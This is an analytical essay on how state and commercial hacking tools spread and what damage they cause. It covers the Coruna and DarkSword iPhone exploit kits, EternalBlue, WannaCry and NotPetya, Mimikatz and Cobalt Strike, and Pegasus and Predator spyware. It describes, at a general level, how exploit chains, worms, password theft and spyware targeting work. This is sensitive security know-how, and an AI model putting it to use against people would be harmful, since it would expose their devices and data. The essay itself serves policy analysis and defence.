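If twenty organisations hold exploits for ten years and the public learns of two losses, the apparent rate is two losses in 200 holder-years, or 1% a year. At that rate, twenty organisations holding the same exploit would have an 18% chance each year that at least one of them lost it. If the public learns of only one loss in three, the true rate is 3% and the chance is about 46%. The known cases don't show which figure is closer to the truth, but several of those losses stayed hidden for a year or more, so a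 short list of public leaks is weak evidence that secret tools are safe.

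## Spy-grade iPhone exploits that reached criminals

Outsiders learned of the largest losses described so far because someone published the stolen files. Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, spread without being published. During 2025, Google researchers saw a spyware vendor's customer use it, then a suspected Russian espionage group, and then Chinese thieves. A second kit, DarkSword, also passed between several spying operations, but in March 2026 someone put a version online for anyone to download. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much harm publication adds once a secret tool is already spreading.

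### Coruna's three known users

An exploit kit combines one or more exploit chains with code that checks each visiting device and picks the chain that fits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits in five chains in the kit of the same name. Together, the chains cover iPhones running iOS 13.0 (released in September 2019) through 17.2.1 (December 2023). The victim only has to open a web page. One exploit runs the attacker's code in the Safari browser, others break out of the sandbox around it, and the last ones take over the core of the operating system. The developers wrote their notes in native English, and the most advanced exploits used unpublished techniques.

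Google first captured part of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used it against a phone running iOS 17.2. That summer the same exploits turned up on hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of local shops and industrial equipment sellers. The hackers, whom Google suspects of spying for Russia, attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. Google and Ukraine's computer emergency team cleaned up the sites.

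By the end of the year, Coruna was on a large number of fake Chinese finance and cryptocurrency sites, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone, wherever its owner was. The thieves' software could take data from 18 apps, mainly cryptocurrency wallets, and searched notes for words such as "backup phrase" and "bank account". Google learned the kit's name because the thieves had installed the developers' debug version on one site, with the internal names still readable. The mobile security company iVerify, which had been studying Coruna independently, described the attacks as the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones, SecurityWeek reported.

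The usual figure for the number of devices the thieves hacked is more than 42,000. Smalley (2026) repeats it in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* without explaining how the devices were counted. Smalley also says the thieves took cryptocurrency from all of them, which is doubtful because many iPhone owners have none.

### Where Coruna came from

Google has not named who wrote the Coruna exploit kit and says it is "unclear" how the kit passed from one user to another. PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life as iPhone hacking tools* reports that security researchers have suggested it grew out of tools used by the US government.

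The technical evidence includes two Coruna exploits that use flaws also exploited in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Russia's security service blamed American intelligence, but Kaspersky did not name a culprit. The shared flaws alone do not prove that the same developer wrote both sets of exploits, because Apple patched the flaws in 2023 and another developer could have written new exploits for them. The English notes don't rule out many developers either, since exploit companies in several countries work in English.

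More direct testimony came from former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that the company's Trenchant division had developed at least part of Coruna. If so, Peter Williams's sales to Operation Zero are an obvious possible route. The dates fit, and Operation Zero is a Russian broker, which would help explain how a Russian espionage group got the kit. Smalley treats the link as established. But the products that Williams's components attacked remain secret, and the former employees' account leaves open who took Coruna. Even a proven link would not explain how the kit reached the Chinese thieves.

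### A second-hand market

Google infers from this succession of users that there is "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits", but it did not observe a sale. A thief could also have copied the kit from a customer's server, or a target could have recorded it in use, as probably happened to the NSA. Recording seems less likely for Coruna because the kit sends each phone only the exploits that fit it, and the Chinese thieves had all five chains and a debug version. Most likely someone sold, gave away or stole the original files.

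A resale market would make commercial sense. Suppose an old exploit chain still works on 5% of iPhones. A spy who wants to read one careful official's messages will probably find it useless, but a thief who can show a web page to a million iPhone users can attack 50,000 of them. A patch therefore removes much of an exploit's value to its first buyer but leaves it valuable to criminals, who may then be able to afford it. A seller whose instalments stop when the exploit is patched has a reason to look for such buyers.

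Google had seen spyware vendors' exploits used by others before. In August 2024 it reported that hackers it linked to APT29, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence, had attacked visitors to Mongolian government websites. Their exploits were identical or very similar to ones used earlier by NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware, and by Intellexa, which sells Predator. The vendors had used the exploits as zero-days, but the hackers used them after patches were out, so they could reach only people who had not updated. Google did not know how the hackers got the exploits.

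### DarkSword before the leak

DarkSword works on a narrower range of iPhones, running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), it uses six vulnerabilities, three of which attackers exploited before Apple had a patch. Google first saw it in early November 2025, on a site that imitated Snapchat to attack people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month, Google found it in Turkey, in activity associated with the Turkish spyware vendor PARS Defense. A different PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January 2026. The Russian group that had used Coruna against Ukrainians was using DarkSword against them by December 2025.

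All of these users adapted the same basic code. The first user's copy gained support for newer iOS versions in steps during November. A comment beside one setting in the Russian group's copy suggests that the group did not know whether the exploit needed it. Google concludes that all the users built on the work of the same developers. DarkSword therefore looks like a product with several customers, as in the non-exclusive sales in the Hacking Team emails, although Google does not say who sold it or whether every user paid.

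Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple had fixed most of them by the end of the year and fixed the last in iOS 26.3. Google described the kit publicly on March 18, 2026.

### Mass attacks after the leak

Within a week of that announcement, a newer version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing website, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *An Instagram ad was all it took*. Researchers warned that the leak would "democratize" attacks once reserved for states, CyberScoop reported in *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*. iVerify estimated that about 270 million devices were vulnerable to the leaked code, according to Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk*. The estimate does not show how many devices were actually attacked.

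Criminals picked up the leaked code. By August, seven or eight independent groups were using it, according to the Russian news report *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (Antipov, 2026). The largest documented campaign bought online advertisements whose landing pages attacked iPhones with Coruna or DarkSword, depending on the phone's software. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to the campaign between May and November and found that it targeted over 47 countries. The operators' software recorded which sales channel had brought in the victim of each wallet theft.

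Some attackers don't need the victim to tap an advertisement. iVerify's *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes a DarkSword attack that began when an advertisement loaded while someone was scrolling through Instagram. A different group later attacked the same person through a link. Both groups were probably after cryptocurrency, and nothing about the person suggested a target for spies.

Another operation, DeadTag, bought expired domains that thousands of sites still loaded code from, and sold the sites' traffic to others. Some visitors ended up on a page that attacked iPhones with DarkSword. Pogorelec reports an estimated 135 million monthly visits to the affected sites, but the researchers gave no count of infected phones. On November 16, hijacked code ran on the websites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC. It was set up to load an iPhone exploit kit, but The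 Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) found no report of a phone being taken over.

Spies kept using DarkSword too. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites a Ukrainian government report from September that described attacks through hacked news and government sites. The French security company Sekoia found APT29 using the chain in October. Some of the hacked sites were likely to attract military visitors, but Sekoia could not tell whether APT29 was targeting particular people or as many unpatched phones as possible, according to *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2026). Leaked code is also useful to a spy agency because its use no longer points to any one group.

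The best available measure of infection rates comes from iVerify's free phone checks. In November 2026 it reported 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 consumer scans, and criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of its detections. If that share holds for consumers, the two kits caused roughly 0.8 infections per 1,000 scans, and commercial spyware such as Pegasus caused most of the remaining 0.3. Two years earlier, before either kit was in circulation, iVerify had found Pegasus on 2.5 of every 1,000 devices, but many of the people it checked then had reason to suspect spyware. The new figures come from hundreds of thousands of scans by a broader public. They still cover only people who chose to run a check, and iVerify sells protection against these attacks, so its rate is not a reliable estimate for all iPhones.

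### How Apple and the app makers responded

In March 2026 Apple released fixes for phones still running iOS 15 and 16 and published a support page urging everyone to update, according to 9to5Mac. The page also recommended Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts features attackers often use. Coruna stops if it detects that Lockdown Mode is on. On April 2, Help Net Security reported on iOS 18 security updates that protect against DarkSword.

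Apple also warns people it believes have been targeted with spyware. However, Starks (2026) reports in *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* that iVerify found no one infected by either kit who had received such a warning. iVerify suggests that Apple may be focusing too much on states and well-known spyware vendors. If so, its warnings miss the people criminals attack with spy tools.

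App makers have started pressing users to update. In late November Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, wrote that "iPhone users are being hacked on a massive scale". On November 30 WhatsApp announced that everyone with a vulnerable iOS version would have to update over the coming weeks. It cited a surge in malware infections, according to Arghire's *Telegram, WhatsApp Urge Users to Immediately Update Older iPhones* (2026). Neither company named the malware, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) makes the plausible inference that it was Coruna and DarkSword.

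### Old flaws and old phones

The iPhones that Coruna broke into in 2025 were running old software. By January 2024, when Apple released iOS 17.3, it had fixed every browser flaw that the kit used to get in. Google lists no fix for five of the 23 exploits, but those only defeat a protection inside the phone, so an attacker can't use them without first getting in through the browser. Anyone who installed iOS 17.3 when it came out was therefore safe from Coruna more than a year before Google first saw the kit.

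Attackers used the flaw as a zero-day before Apple fixed it in iOS 17.3. While they kept it from Apple, even owners who installed every update were exposed. The same was true of DarkSword's three zero-days.

Keeping exploit code secret after a patch helps people who have not updated, because criminals must write or buy an exploit before they can attack them. DarkSword shows how much this can help. Google knew of attacks in four countries before the leak, and within eight months criminals were using the kit in dozens. The comparison is loose, because the same criminals also used Coruna and researchers were looking harder by then. Secrecy did not keep Coruna from thieves, who used it to attack phones anywhere in the world although nobody had published the code. It gave Coruna's later victims time to update, but they did not know they needed to. That time is also likely to shrink as AI models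 get better at turning patches into exploits, which Shehada and Qian's models did for Linux.

Some owners could not have protected themselves by updating. Google's report includes a Coruna infection of a phone running iOS 15.8.5, a late security release for older devices. The browser flaw that matches that version was listed as fixed only in iOS 16.2, which older phones such as the iPhone 7 cannot run. Owners of such phones could install every update Apple offered and apparently remain vulnerable until the March 2026 fixes, more than three years after newer phones got theirs.

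Criminals may also come to target newer software. Roshan and Stein found that the advertising campaign's code has a separate option, GhostWave, for phones already patched against DarkSword, and a fallback for iOS 26.3. The copy they found lacked the exploit file for that fallback, so it is unclear whether the fallback works.

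## Damage from leaked state tools and from public attack tools

Nobody has published an estimate of what Coruna and DarkSword cost their victims. Officials and companies did estimate the damage from two large attacks that used EternalBlue, the NSA exploit that leaked in 2017. Public attack tools appear in far more break-ins, but few people have tried to estimate how much of the damage would not have happened without them.

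### EternalBlue in secret and in public

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It could take over another computer without a password or any action by the user. Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* cites a Washington Post report that the NSA used it "for more than five years", so the agency probably had it by early 2012. Former NSA employees and officials told the Post that they had worried about the exploit long before it leaked, according to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017). SC Magazine reported that some staff wanted to tell Microsoft, but the agency kept the flaw secret.

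Microsoft had been offering a patch for a month when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14, 2017. Criminals soon used the exploit to mine the cryptocurrency Monero on other people's computers. The security firm Proofpoint thought this operation might have been larger than WannaCry, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. It attracted much less attention because it slowed computers down without locking anyone out.

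WannaCry began on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, and it spread as a worm, copying itself from one computer to the next. It infected more than 300,000 computers in over 150 countries. A British researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

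NotPetya followed on June 27. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used, and from there it spread through the internal networks of multinational firms. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia in February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too.

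After WannaCry, Microsoft publicly criticised the US government for keeping software flaws secret. According to Fortune (2017), other technology executives told reporters privately that they agreed, while senior officials replied that the United States was unusually careful in handling flaws.

### How people arrived at the damage figures

In England, WannaCry disrupted a third of NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, and 595 general practices. A UK Parliament committee heard that about 19,000 hospital appointments were cancelled. The health department put the total cost at £92 million. Computer Weekly reported that £19 million of this was lost output and £73 million was the cost of restoring data and systems.

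Officials based parts of this estimate on assumptions because they had no full set of bills. They assumed that the attack disrupted 1% of all NHS care for one week (Digital Health, 2018). The NHS in England was spending roughly £2 billion a week, so 1% of a week's care comes to about £20 million. For IT support during the attack, they assumed that each of 80 badly affected trusts needed one specialist for five days. That came to £500,000, or £1,250 per person per day. The department called its 1% figure approximate, but using 0.5% instead would lower the total by only about a tenth, because most of the total is for restoration work.

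Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* notes that nobody collected data on general practices at the time. Imperial's researchers used recorded changes in hospital activity to value the lost activity at £5.9 million. That figure leaves out general practices and the cost of repairing computers, so it does not contradict the £92 million. Neither figure includes the roughly £275 million the department planned to spend on better security by the end of 2021, some of which was already overdue.

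Worldwide figures for WannaCry are less reliable. Within days of the attack, the risk-modelling company Cyence said losses could reach $4 billion, but this was a projection rather than a count of actual losses.

The usual figure for NotPetya is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Wired, in a passage that Xanni (2018) quotes. The White House has not published its method. Six large victims reported losses that add up to about $2.3 billion:

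| Company | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals) | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (construction materials) | $384 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million |
| Mondelēz (food) | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $129 million |

The remaining $7.7 billion would have to come from other victims and from companies that depended on them. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption to the customers of NotPetya's direct victims amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Four times $2.3 billion is about $9 billion, which makes the White House figure plausible. But the match could be a coincidence, and lost profits differ somewhat from damage to the economy, because some of a victim's business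 goes to its competitors.

### Public tools in criminal hands

*Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (Litvak, 2020) divides attack tools into closed-source products such as Cobalt Strike, open-source programs that work as they are, and open-source code that a programmer has to build into something else. Metasploit and Mimikatz belong to the second group.

The security company Rapid7 maintains Metasploit, a free collection of exploits and supporting programs. Metasploit included a version of EternalBlue within weeks of the Shadow Brokers' leak, so the damage from some later attacks with that exploit counts as damage from both a leaked state tool and a public one.

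According to Smarter MSP, Mimikatz began in 2011 as a demonstration that Windows left users' passwords in a computer's memory. Its French author, Benjamin Delpy, released it after Microsoft declined to treat the problem as a flaw. An attacker who already has administrator rights on one computer can use Mimikatz to collect the passwords of people who have logged in there, and then log in to other computers as them.

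Mirai broke into cameras, home routers and similar devices by trying their factory passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. Its creators posted the source code at the end of September 2016, after carrying out large attacks with it. Three weeks later, other people used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. In November another version knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. No official body has produced a damage total for Mirai comparable to the NotPetya figure. Publication clearly multiplied the number of attackers, and HEAL Security describes Mirai control servers still running years later.

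Litvak also tried to measure how widely attackers reuse open-source tools. In *The OST map*, Litvak describes deriving recognisable patterns from the tools' code and searching for them in millions of malware samples. The study covered 129 tools, whose users ranged from petty criminal gangs to governments (Information Security Buzz, 2020). Matching code is good evidence that someone built malware from a public tool, but it doesn't show whether they would have managed without one. Litvak writes that unskilled attackers use these tools to make up for research and development they can't do themselves. A government can usually do that work, so a public tool may save it only some time.

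Estimates of how common Cobalt Strike is differ widely, mainly because they count different things:

- Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) looked for the servers from which people control attack tools. Cobalt Strike ran on more than half of those it found in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024, and Metasploit came second with over 10%. Legitimate security testers run some of these servers.
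- Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) counted the intrusions that Google's incident responders investigated. Beacon, the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on a victim's computer, appeared in 28% of them in 2021 but only 2% in 2025.
- Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) examined 661 cases, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Cobalt Strike barely made the top 35 tools. Impacket, a free toolkit for working with Windows networks, led the list, and its use had risen 83% in a year.

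Counting methods can also make a tool look more common than it is. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that attack tools of this kind were the second most common category of software that attackers used after exploiting a flaw. But it counted by flaw, so a single campaign that used Cobalt Strike with thirteen flaws counted as much as thirteen campaigns with one flaw each. A ransomware group's use of Mimikatz and Impacket was likewise linked to ten flaws. According to its *Top threats*, the security company Red Canary ranks threats by the share of its customers affected, so that one large incident doesn't distort the list.

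The same Recorded Future report lists 215 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026. Public exploit code existed for 66 of them. For the rest, more than two-thirds of the total, attackers apparently had to write, buy or steal an exploit. Attackers did not always use public code quickly. In the 52 cases where Sophos could identify the flaws used, the median time from publication of an exploit to an attack was 296.5 days. A single SonicWall flaw accounts for two-thirds of those cases, so the median may not hold for other flaws.

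### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

In 2021 criminals used a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool, against Ireland's public health service. According to Microsoft, they took over more than 80% of its IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. The health service's chief executive put the immediate cost at about €100 million, similar to the English health department's estimate for the WannaCry attack, which relied on a leaked NSA exploit.

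In 2023 Microsoft, the health sector's security association Health-ISAC and Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, began technical and legal action to remove pirated copies of the tool from the internet. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes these as cracked copies of older versions. Police joined the effort in July 2024 with Operation Morpheus. They and their partners reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593.

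Fortra says that the number of unauthorised copies it observed fell by 80% in two years, and that copies now stay online after detection for less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra is reporting on its own product, but Mandiant's figures also show a steep decline. But that decline began before the campaign. The share of intrusions involving Beacon dropped from 28% to 15% between 2021 and 2022, which is half of the total fall from 2021 to 2025.

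It is less clear that the campaign reduced crime. Victims paid about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024, according to figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. But Chainalysis raised its 2024 total from an initial $813 million and says the 2025 total may eventually exceed $900 million, so payments may not have fallen. They did fall from about $1.25 billion in 2023, but police disrupted two of the biggest ransomware gangs during that period, and more victims refused to pay. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that police action against criminals' servers often had only a temporary effect.

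The most likely explanation is that many criminals switched tools. They had many alternatives, including Impacket, and other parts of an attack were getting cheaper. The Record reported that the average price of access to a company's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. If criminals can easily replace a tool, its presence in thousands of attacks is weak evidence of how much damage it added.

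### Total damage and added damage

The damage that a tool adds is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A rough calculation has two parts:

added damage = damage in attacks that used the tool × share of that damage that would not have occurred without it

Suppose ransomware does $1 billion of damage in a year, and attacks that used a certain public tool account for $300 million of it. If the attackers could have caused 90% of that $300 million with other tools, the public tool added $30 million of damage. If they could have caused only half, it added $150 million. Incident responders can help estimate the $300 million, but they rarely learn what an attacker would have done with different tools.

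Defenders use public tools too, so a full account would subtract the losses they prevent. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) summarises the dispute. Critics say that publishing such tools lets attackers outsource their development work, while supporters say that the tools train new researchers and help defenders test their own systems. In the example, if testing with the tool prevented $50 million of damage, publication would have saved a net $20 million on the first assumption and lost a net $100 million on the second, even though the tool would appear in the same number of attacks.

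It is also hard to compare a rare disaster with a steady loss. Spread over the decade from 2017, NotPetya's $10 billion comes to $1 billion a year, not far from annual ransom payments. But a count that began in 2018 would leave NotPetya out, and a second attack of that size would double the average. Ransom payments also exclude lost business and repairs, which make up most or all of the NotPetya figure. If those costs came to four times the ransoms, they would total about $4 billion a year and match NotPetya's damage in two and a half years. The multiplier of four is arbitrary, and nobody has established the right one. Many ransomware attacks also use stolen passwords and ordinary administration software, so even an exact total for ransomware would not measure the damage done by public attack tools.

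### NotPetya's two ways of spreading

NotPetya combined leaked NSA exploits with the password-stealing technique that Mimikatz had made famous. Fox-IT, which analysed it during the outbreak, found that it used EternalBlue to move between computers and carried a component very similar to part of Mimikatz. NotPetya could therefore infect even a fully patched computer by logging in with a password stolen from another machine.

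The British security company NCC Group later built a harmless imitation, EternalGlue, and released it on an isolated part of a customer's network. It started on one computer with few privileges, found three that lacked the Microsoft patch, and used the exploit to take full control of them. Within ten minutes it had spread through the whole department's network with stolen login details, and two minutes later it reached the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts. By the time the customer stopped the test after 45 minutes, it had taken over all 107 computers.

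In the test, EternalGlue infected three computers using the NSA exploit and almost all the rest using stolen passwords. But it needed the exploit to get the privileges that let it steal passwords, so without the exploit the test might have ended at the first computer. The real NotPetya did not always need the exploit for this, because it could start stealing passwords at once where the Ukrainian accounting software ran with administrator rights.

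An invented example shows why nobody can divide the $10 billion between the two methods. Suppose that an attack on a company with 100 computers would turn out as follows:

| Methods available to the attacker | Computers lost |
|---|---|
| Exploit and password theft | 100 |
| Password theft only | 60 |
| Exploit only | 5 |

The company would have saved 40 computers if the attack had not used the exploit, and 95 if it had not used password theft. The total, 135, is more than the company had because some computers were lost only when both methods worked together, and these are counted twice. Dividing the $10 billion between the two methods therefore requires a rule for splitting the overlap, and there is no evidence for choosing one rule over another.

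### If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012

If the NSA had reported the EternalBlue flaw soon after it began using it, and Microsoft had patched it in 2012, Windows users would have had about five years to install the patch before WannaCry, instead of 59 days. Windows XP computers would have received it in an ordinary update, because Microsoft supported XP until April 2014. Instead, Microsoft released a patch to all XP users only after WannaCry had started to spread. But XP was a small part of the outbreak. Most infected computers ran Windows 7, and their owners had not installed the March update.

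The extra years would probably have prevented most of WannaCry, because the worm depended on this flaw to spread. Suppose each infected computer reaches 20 others before someone disconnects it. If 10% of those lack the patch, each infection leads to two more and the outbreak grows. If only 1% lack it, each infection leads to 0.2 more on average, and the outbreak soon dies out. Some badly maintained networks would still have been infected, since organisations can leave flaws unpatched for many years. Sophos's cases from 2025 include attacks that used flaws dating back to 2008.

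The effect on NotPetya is harder to judge because in NCC Group's test three unpatched computers were enough. If each computer on a 107-computer network has a 3% chance of lacking the patch, the chance that at least one lacks it is about 96%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to about 10%. Earlier reporting could therefore have kept NotPetya out of many networks where it had no other way to get administrator rights. It would have made less difference where the accounting software already gave it those rights.

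NotPetya also used a second leaked NSA exploit, EternalRomance, which attacked a different flaw in the same part of Windows. The NSA would have had to report that flaw as well, unless Microsoft's engineers or other researchers had found it while examining the code around the first. Buckeye, the group that reused the NSA's DoublePulsar program, was exploiting the EternalRomance flaw by 2016, so an early report would have protected its targets too.

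If the NSA had reported the flaw early, it would have given up an unusually productive source of intelligence. A former employee told the Washington Post that using EternalBlue was like "fishing with dynamite". Early reporting would have reduced the damage from WannaCry and probably from NotPetya. But outsiders do not know what the agency learned from the exploit or whether others could have replaced it, so the reduced damage does not prove that keeping the flaw secret was wrong on balance.

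### If Delpy had never published Mimikatz

The people behind NotPetya could probably have built it without Mimikatz. The United States has charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack, and their service had the skill to write its own password stealer. Attackers had known since the 1990s that they could log in to Windows computers using stolen password data without knowing the password, and other free programs for collecting such data were available by 2011. Without Mimikatz, NotPetya might have appeared later or spread less reliably, but a version with a different password stealer seems more likely than no attack.

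Windows might also have been less secure if Delpy had kept Mimikatz private. Microsoft had declined to treat passwords in memory as a flaw, but from 2013 onwards it changed Windows so that newer versions no longer kept them there in readable form by default. Mimikatz was a large part of the pressure to do so. Without its publication, skilled attackers could have gone on using the weakness while most defenders knew little about it. Many computers still had the old behaviour when NotPetya struck in 2017, so they had not yet gained this benefit.

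A ransomware gang with no programmers benefits much more from a free, dependable tool than a military hacking unit does. Without Mimikatz, some gangs would have failed to get beyond the first computer, at least until someone else released a similar program. The attacks it made possible could add up to a large loss over fifteen years, but no study has measured it. The decline of Cobalt Strike suggests that criminals now replace one tool with another fairly easily. Fewer alternatives existed in 2011, so recent experience may understate how much Mimikatz helped criminals at first.

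### Which comparisons hold up

The evidence is best for comparing two ways of handling the same flaw, and reporting the EternalBlue flaw years earlier would very probably have led to less damage than keeping it secret and then losing the exploit. People who favour secrecy can rightly reply that WannaCry used the exploit after someone published it, and that better NSA security would have prevented the attack without the flaw being reported. But keeping the flaw secret left hundreds of millions of computers depending on the NSA never losing the exploit. Early reporting would have reduced the harm even if the exploit had still leaked.

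Public tools appear in far more intrusions than any leaked NSA exploit, but none has been documented as the only important ingredient in an event on NotPetya's scale. A leaked exploit is especially dangerous in a worm, because it can break into thousands of computers without anyone choosing them. Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike mostly help an attacker who has already got into a network. Secrecy therefore doesn't explain all of the difference, which comes from what the tools do as well as from who was allowed to have them.

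No one can yet show whether public tools or leaked state tools have added more damage in total. For public tools, there is no figure for how much crime would have happened without them. For state tools, the known total depends heavily on one White House estimate with no published method, and some leaked tools may have caused harm that nobody traced to them. Incident-response firms could help by recording what attackers do when a defender blocks a public tool. If most switch to another within hours, the tool added little damage, but if many give up, restricting it would be worth much more than the Cobalt Strike campaign suggests.

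## Commercial spyware used as sold

EternalBlue caused its known damage after the NSA lost control of it. Commercial spyware harms people without a leak or theft, because the government that pays for it chooses whose phone to break into. The best-documented product is NSO Group's Pegasus. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on its users, and the case made public many of the company's manuals, presentations and staff depositions. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) uses them to describe how Pegasus works.

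### From a phone number to a live microphone

A Pegasus operator opens a "case", which might cover one investigation or one organisation, and adds people to it, often needing only a phone number. Pegasus checks whether the number belongs to a smartphone, whether the phone is an iPhone or an Android, which messaging apps it has and which country it is in. It then compares the number's country code and the phone's location with the customer's licence.

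If the licence allows the attack, Pegasus suggests a method under a general label such as "iOS Covert", so the operator doesn't need to know which vulnerability the method uses. "Covert" attacks are zero-click. When NSO has no zero-click exploit for a phone, Pegasus helps the operator write a message to tempt the target into opening a link.

Once the spyware is on the phone, the operator can view the collected data in a browser console, sorted into calls, messages, photos, locations and so on. The operator can turn on the microphone, take a picture with the camera, or schedule a recording for a meeting in the target's calendar. Pegasus also appears to collect saved passwords and login tokens, which may let the operator keep reading the target's online accounts after the spyware is gone from the phone.

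A Pegasus customer keeps the console and the collected data on its own premises, but NSO runs much of the rest of the system. NSO's staff write the exploits, rent the servers that hide the customer's identity, and register the false accounts that send the attacks. A support centre monitors every customer's system around the clock. Pegasus would soon stop working without NSO's upkeep.

Intellexa's Predator depends almost entirely on getting the phone to open a malicious link, according to leaked company files in Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025). Links are risky for the operator because a suspicious target can forward one to researchers. Intellexa therefore developed ways to open the link without the target's help. One of them, Aladdin, places an online advertisement that attacks the phone as soon as the ad appears on the screen. The operator identifies the target's phone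 by its internet address, which a domestic mobile company can supply.

### What the vendor can see and switch off

NSO has long said that it does not operate Pegasus and cannot see how customers use it. WhatsApp's lawyers cited NSO executives' testimony to argue the opposite, describing the customers' role as "minimal", The Record reported. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the customer chooses the person and presses a button, and NSO's system does everything else.

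According to an NSO product description, support staff receive security alerts from customers' systems but cannot see information about targets. An interviewee in OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says* objects that NSO has nevertheless guaranteed that particular people were not targets. NSO might have learned this from customers, whose contracts require them to open their systems during a misuse investigation, but outsiders cannot check such a guarantee.

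NSO can limit how customers use its spyware. A licence caps the number of people a customer may target and the number of phones it may infect at once, and it lists the permitted countries. Most customers cannot attack American or Israeli numbers. NSO wrote in 2021 that it had not yet determined whether technology could also stop customers from targeting vulnerable groups. This is harder because a phone number shows its country but not its owner's profession. NSO can also suspend a customer.

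Intellexa had more access to its customers' systems than NSO admits to having. In a training video from mid-2023, an instructor connects to a live customer system through TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-support program. Its control panel lists at least ten apparent customers. The instructor then opens logs of what appear to be real infection attempts, including one against someone in Kazakhstan. Another window on the same computer shows the login page for the customer's Predator console. Amnesty International could not establish whether Intellexa had such access to every customer or at all times. A lawyer for Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, replied that Dilian had not committed any crime or operated any cyber system.

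Such access would let a vendor notice abuse and stop it. It would also give a private company a way into the victims' messages and photos.

### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence that someone attacked a particular person usually comes from that person's phone. Amnesty International's Security Lab and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, search phone logs for traces such as contact with a known spyware server. NSO gives each customer separate attack accounts, so that exposing one does not expose the others. If the same account turns up on two phones, the same customer probably attacked both. Amnesty International has found no exception in hundreds of cases, and NSO's documents now confirm the practice.

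Forensic work rarely reveals which government was the customer. Finding no spyware on a phone also proves little, because phones overwrite old logs and some spyware deletes its traces.

Court evidence gives a better idea of scale. An exhibit in the WhatsApp case lists 1,223 people in 51 countries whom Pegasus customers attacked through the app in April and May 2019, according to heise online's *Court names details of 1223 attacks on WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware*. They include 456 people in Mexico (CTech reports 423), 100 in India, 82 in Bahrain and 69 in Morocco. Some may have been criminal suspects, so the list doesn't prove 1,223 abuses. But it covers only two months and attacks through one app, and NSO's customers were also attacking iPhones through Apple's iMessage that year.

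NSO objects that a phone's location does not identify the customer. This is true in some cases, since the list includes eleven people in Syria, where NSO is not allowed to sell. But according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO's own lawyer told the judge that each licence covered particular territories, which strengthens the link between location and customer in other cases. The lawyer also named Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as customers.

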